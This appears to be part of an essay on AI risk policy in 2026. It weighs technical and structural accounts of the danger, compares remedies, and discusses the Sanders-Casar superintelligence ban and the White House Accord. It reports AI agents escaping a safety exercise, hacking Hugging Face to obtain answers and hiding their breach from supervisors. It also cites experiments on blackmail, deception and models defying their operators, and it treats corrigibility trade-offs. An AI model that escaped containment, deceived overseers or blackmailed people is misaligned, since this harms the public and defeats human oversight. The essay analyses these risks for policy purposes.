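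### What should the engineer do on Monday?

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to an assignment. They told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

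A critic of capitalism might explain why OpenAI was building such agents in a hurry. But an engineer trying to prevent the next attack needs to know things like whether the agents learned the trick from each other and how they got out. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, warnings from honest teammates worked far better than rejecting the cheat, which would help the engineer. Marx's account of capital would not lead anyone to that finding, or to Anthropic's discovery that examples of ethical advice reduce blackmail.

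A defender of the structural reading could say that it was never meant to solve the engineer's problem. A historian of road safety doesn't design seat belts, but can explain why carmakers didn't fit them until governments required them to. Similarly, the structural reading can explain why a company sold agents before its safety training covered them. This is a good answer, and Schneier and Sanders divide the problem in much the same way. But accepting it means giving up the idea that capitalism is *the* underlying cause, since the engineer's problem would remain even after reform.

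Speed is a harder problem for the structural reading. The US government sued to break up AT&T in November 1974, and the break-up took effect in January 1984. By contrast, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Many of the left's methods also assume that people can try again. A union that loses a strike can rebuild and strike again five years later, but it might not get that chance if a misaligned superintelligence took over or a few owners no longer needed workers.

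Defenders can point out that governments sometimes move much faster. The United States stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, even though private companies owned the factories. But only a war made that possible. To act as quickly on AI, a government would need some idea of how close the danger was, which it can't get from a theory of ownership.

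The structural reading also has little to offer on builders who aren't mainly after profit. In a speech to the United Nations in September, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Marxists since Lenin have argued that states fight on behalf of their capitalists. Sometimes they do, but if every rivalry between states counts as capitalism, the remedy has to include ending such rivalry, and nobody has a plan for that. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, suggested an agreement with China on inspections and basic safety standards. Unlike nationalisation, it would apply to state-owned laboratories as well as private ones.

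### Remedies under either diagnosis

The table gives a rough idea of what the main proposals would do if each side were right about the problem.

| Remedy | If the danger is an agent nobody controls | If the danger is who owns AI and why |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Essential | Mostly helps whoever sets the goals |
| Outside evaluation | Finds faults the developer missed | Helps if evaluators don't depend on the company |
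| Pause or ban | Buys time for research | Buys time for reform, but leaves ownership alone |
| Legal liability | Discourages failures short of catastrophe | Makes companies pay for harm to others |
| Public ownership | Little direct effect | Shares out the gains |
| Antitrust law | May add competitors to the race | Limits any one company's power |
| Worker power | Keeps people who can notice faults | Protects pay and gives staff a say |
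| Limits on computing | Slows the most capable systems | Gives the public something to bargain with |
| Limits on training data | Might remove some bad examples | Protects the people whose work companies use |

Outside evaluation is the easiest measure to recommend, because a hidden tendency to sabotage matters to everyone, whether the cause is a gap in training or a rushed launch. But the evaluator has to be independent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. AI evaluators whom a developer can dismiss would have a similar conflict of interest.

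Liability also helps under both diagnoses, up to a point. A company that has to pay when its agent forms a cartel or hacks a stranger has a reason to prevent it, much as the guarantees in the simulated market made sellers more honest. The incentive weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Damage worth ten times the company's value would cost it no more than damage that just bankrupted it, and no one could enforce liability after human extinction.

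Worker power deserves more attention from people who fear extinction. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Staff often know about a danger before regulators do, so legal protection for whistleblowers is a safety measure as well as a labour right. But workers may lose leverage as AI does more of their work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the less code engineers write, the less they can do to stop a company by walking out.

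Public ownership could work against a pause. In June 2026 Sanders proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Paying $1,000 a month to about 340 million Americans would cost about $4 trillion a year, far more than AI companies now earn, so the fund could pay that much only if the companies grew enormously. People who expected the money might vote against anything that slowed that growth, including a safety rule. Sanders could avoid some of this by giving the public votes on how the companies behave as well as income from them.

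Antitrust law has the opposite difficulty. An agreement among the leading companies to slow development looks rather like a cartel to a competition lawyer. Breaking up a large developer could also add teams to the race. Governments could reduce the first problem by permitting and supervising narrow safety agreements, while still prosecuting agreements on prices.

Limits on computing appeal to both sides for different reasons. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect workers and guard against existential risks.

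The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. A limit on data centres could make such a pause easier to check, because inspectors can see a building the size of several warehouses more easily than they can tell whether a company is keeping a promise about training. The issue also attracts unusual allies. Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both oppose data centres.

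### One developer or many?

Suppose a company perfectly aligns a very powerful AI with its seven directors. The AI gives no weight to anyone else's interests, so it will carry out any plan the directors like, however much it harms the other eight billion people. Philosophers call the group whose goals an AI serves its *alignment target*. If the target included everyone whose interests matter, there would be no outsiders for the AI to disregard, so abuse doesn't follow from the definition of alignment.

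In practice, alignment techniques may also make it easier to build harmful AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that several of these techniques are general tools for making AI do what somebody wants, and that people with enough access can use them to train a model towards a different goal. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for instance, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and the raters could reward instructions for making nerve gas as easily as refusals to give them. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their variant, which uses feedback from an AI model, would make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

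The trade-off is clearest for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible agent in Anthropic's experiment would have let Kyle Johnson replace it, but it might also let a general who had seized the data centre repurpose it. Developers could teach agents to resist misuse, but an agent that resists its operators whenever it thinks they are wrong is close to misaligned.

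In the scenario about the founder's hidden payment, DeepSeek V4 always obeyed him and GPT-5.5 sometimes defied him. An agent that openly refuses to do serious harm, but doesn't lie to people or stop them from switching it off, would reduce the dangers of both obedience and defiance. Its developers would still have to choose what it refuses, which brings back the question of who decides.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend research on *robustness*, which makes a model behave consistently when people try to trick it. Robustness doesn't directly give anyone more control over the model's goals, and a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be very hard to correct.

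A similar trade-off applies to how many organisations should have powerful AI. A single organisation with it might abuse its power. If ten have it, none can easily dominate the others, but any of them could lose control of its AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 5% chance of building a misaligned AI that ruins everyone, and that the chance of somebody disastrously abusing their power is 20% with one organisation and 2% with ten. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% for one organisation and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ × 0.98 = 41% for ten.

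Suppose alignment research reduces the 5% to 1%. The total becomes 21% for one organisation and 11% for ten, so spreading AI out is now safer. This gives people who want power spread widely a strong reason to support alignment research, even if they distrust the companies doing it. The calculation assumes that well-behaved AI systems can't restrain a bad one. If they could, spreading AI out would look better still.

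Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run it, is the most thorough way to spread it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this also lets people remove the model's safety training with only a little further training, but that it helps independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. They don't think anyone can say in general whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

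Many people could have a say over the strongest models even if only a few organisations run them. For example, a single laboratory answerable to many governments would have few copies to guard and wouldn't have to obey any one owner. It might still become complacent or fall under one government's control, but it would be an alternative to both a monopoly and a free-for-all.

Some measures avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no clear reason why less intense AI races, compulsory outside assessments, clearer liability or checks on who is using powerful models should reduce one risk but increase the other. They therefore put more weight on governance than on narrow technical work. They add that social measures can do less against a sudden takeover. Such measures have to work before anyone releases an AI able and willing to overpower humanity, because no law will restrain it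 afterward.

### Sanders and Casar's ban

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders's office described it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase combines a socialist's complaint about oligarchs with a worry about control that could have come from Bostrom.

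The sponsors unveiled the full bill, now S. 5493, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything to the public. Sanders and Casar's short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

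The bill would also ban anyone from developing, funding or even possessing a system that displays any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call mentions others, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions.

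Reason magazine objects that this would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories already use, and the sponsors more or less agreed when they said that today's models can automate research. The magazine also objects that a person could go to prison for a reckless violation as well as a deliberate one.

The bill bans capacities, and almost any good language model has the capacity to deceive, if only because it can write a convincing liar in a story. Experiments on agentic misalignment instead measure how often a model deceives people when nobody has asked it to. A company that reduced that rate from 96% to zero would gain nothing under this part of the bill. Banning capacities is defensible for a system that could overpower humanity, since a clever enough machine might pass every test of its intentions. But for the agents that companies sell today, it removes a reason to make them behave better.

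Some of the bill's supporters work in the AI industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". An OpenAI safety researcher also endorsed the bill. Neither a theory of corporate marketing nor a purely technical account of AI risk would lead one to expect an employee to oppose his employer's main project, as Scholz does.

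Others who take the dangers seriously think the bill goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it would bind American developers before any such agreement existed. In a race, that could let someone less careful take the lead.

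The bill is quite a modest structural reform. It would put a public authority between the companies and their most dangerous products, but the same shareholders would still own the companies. Sanders deals with ownership in the wealth-fund bill. Without that bill, the ban would still let owners benefit from replacing workers with existing AI systems. But the fund would not end the AI race by itself.

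In early December the ban was not close to becoming law. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, though only a president can formally declare one. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, writes that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him by then. But a determined minority can block most Senate bills that lack 60 votes, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Casar has talked about trying a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and he hopes some Republicans might support the bill.

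### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that they promised protection against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

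Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little unfair because it leaves out the independent audits, which are among the few measures that would help under either diagnosis. An outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's containment was too weak before a thousand agents got through it.

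The accord does much less about the pressure to hurry. Trump used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition, the opposite of the limits both sides have reason to like. The promise is also voluntary, so a company can legally ignore a bad audit and release the model, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to overtake it. A week earlier, Casar had objected more generally that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

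The audits could become more useful if the government made them compulsory, but it would also have to decide what happens to a company that fails one. The White House was considering compulsory audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
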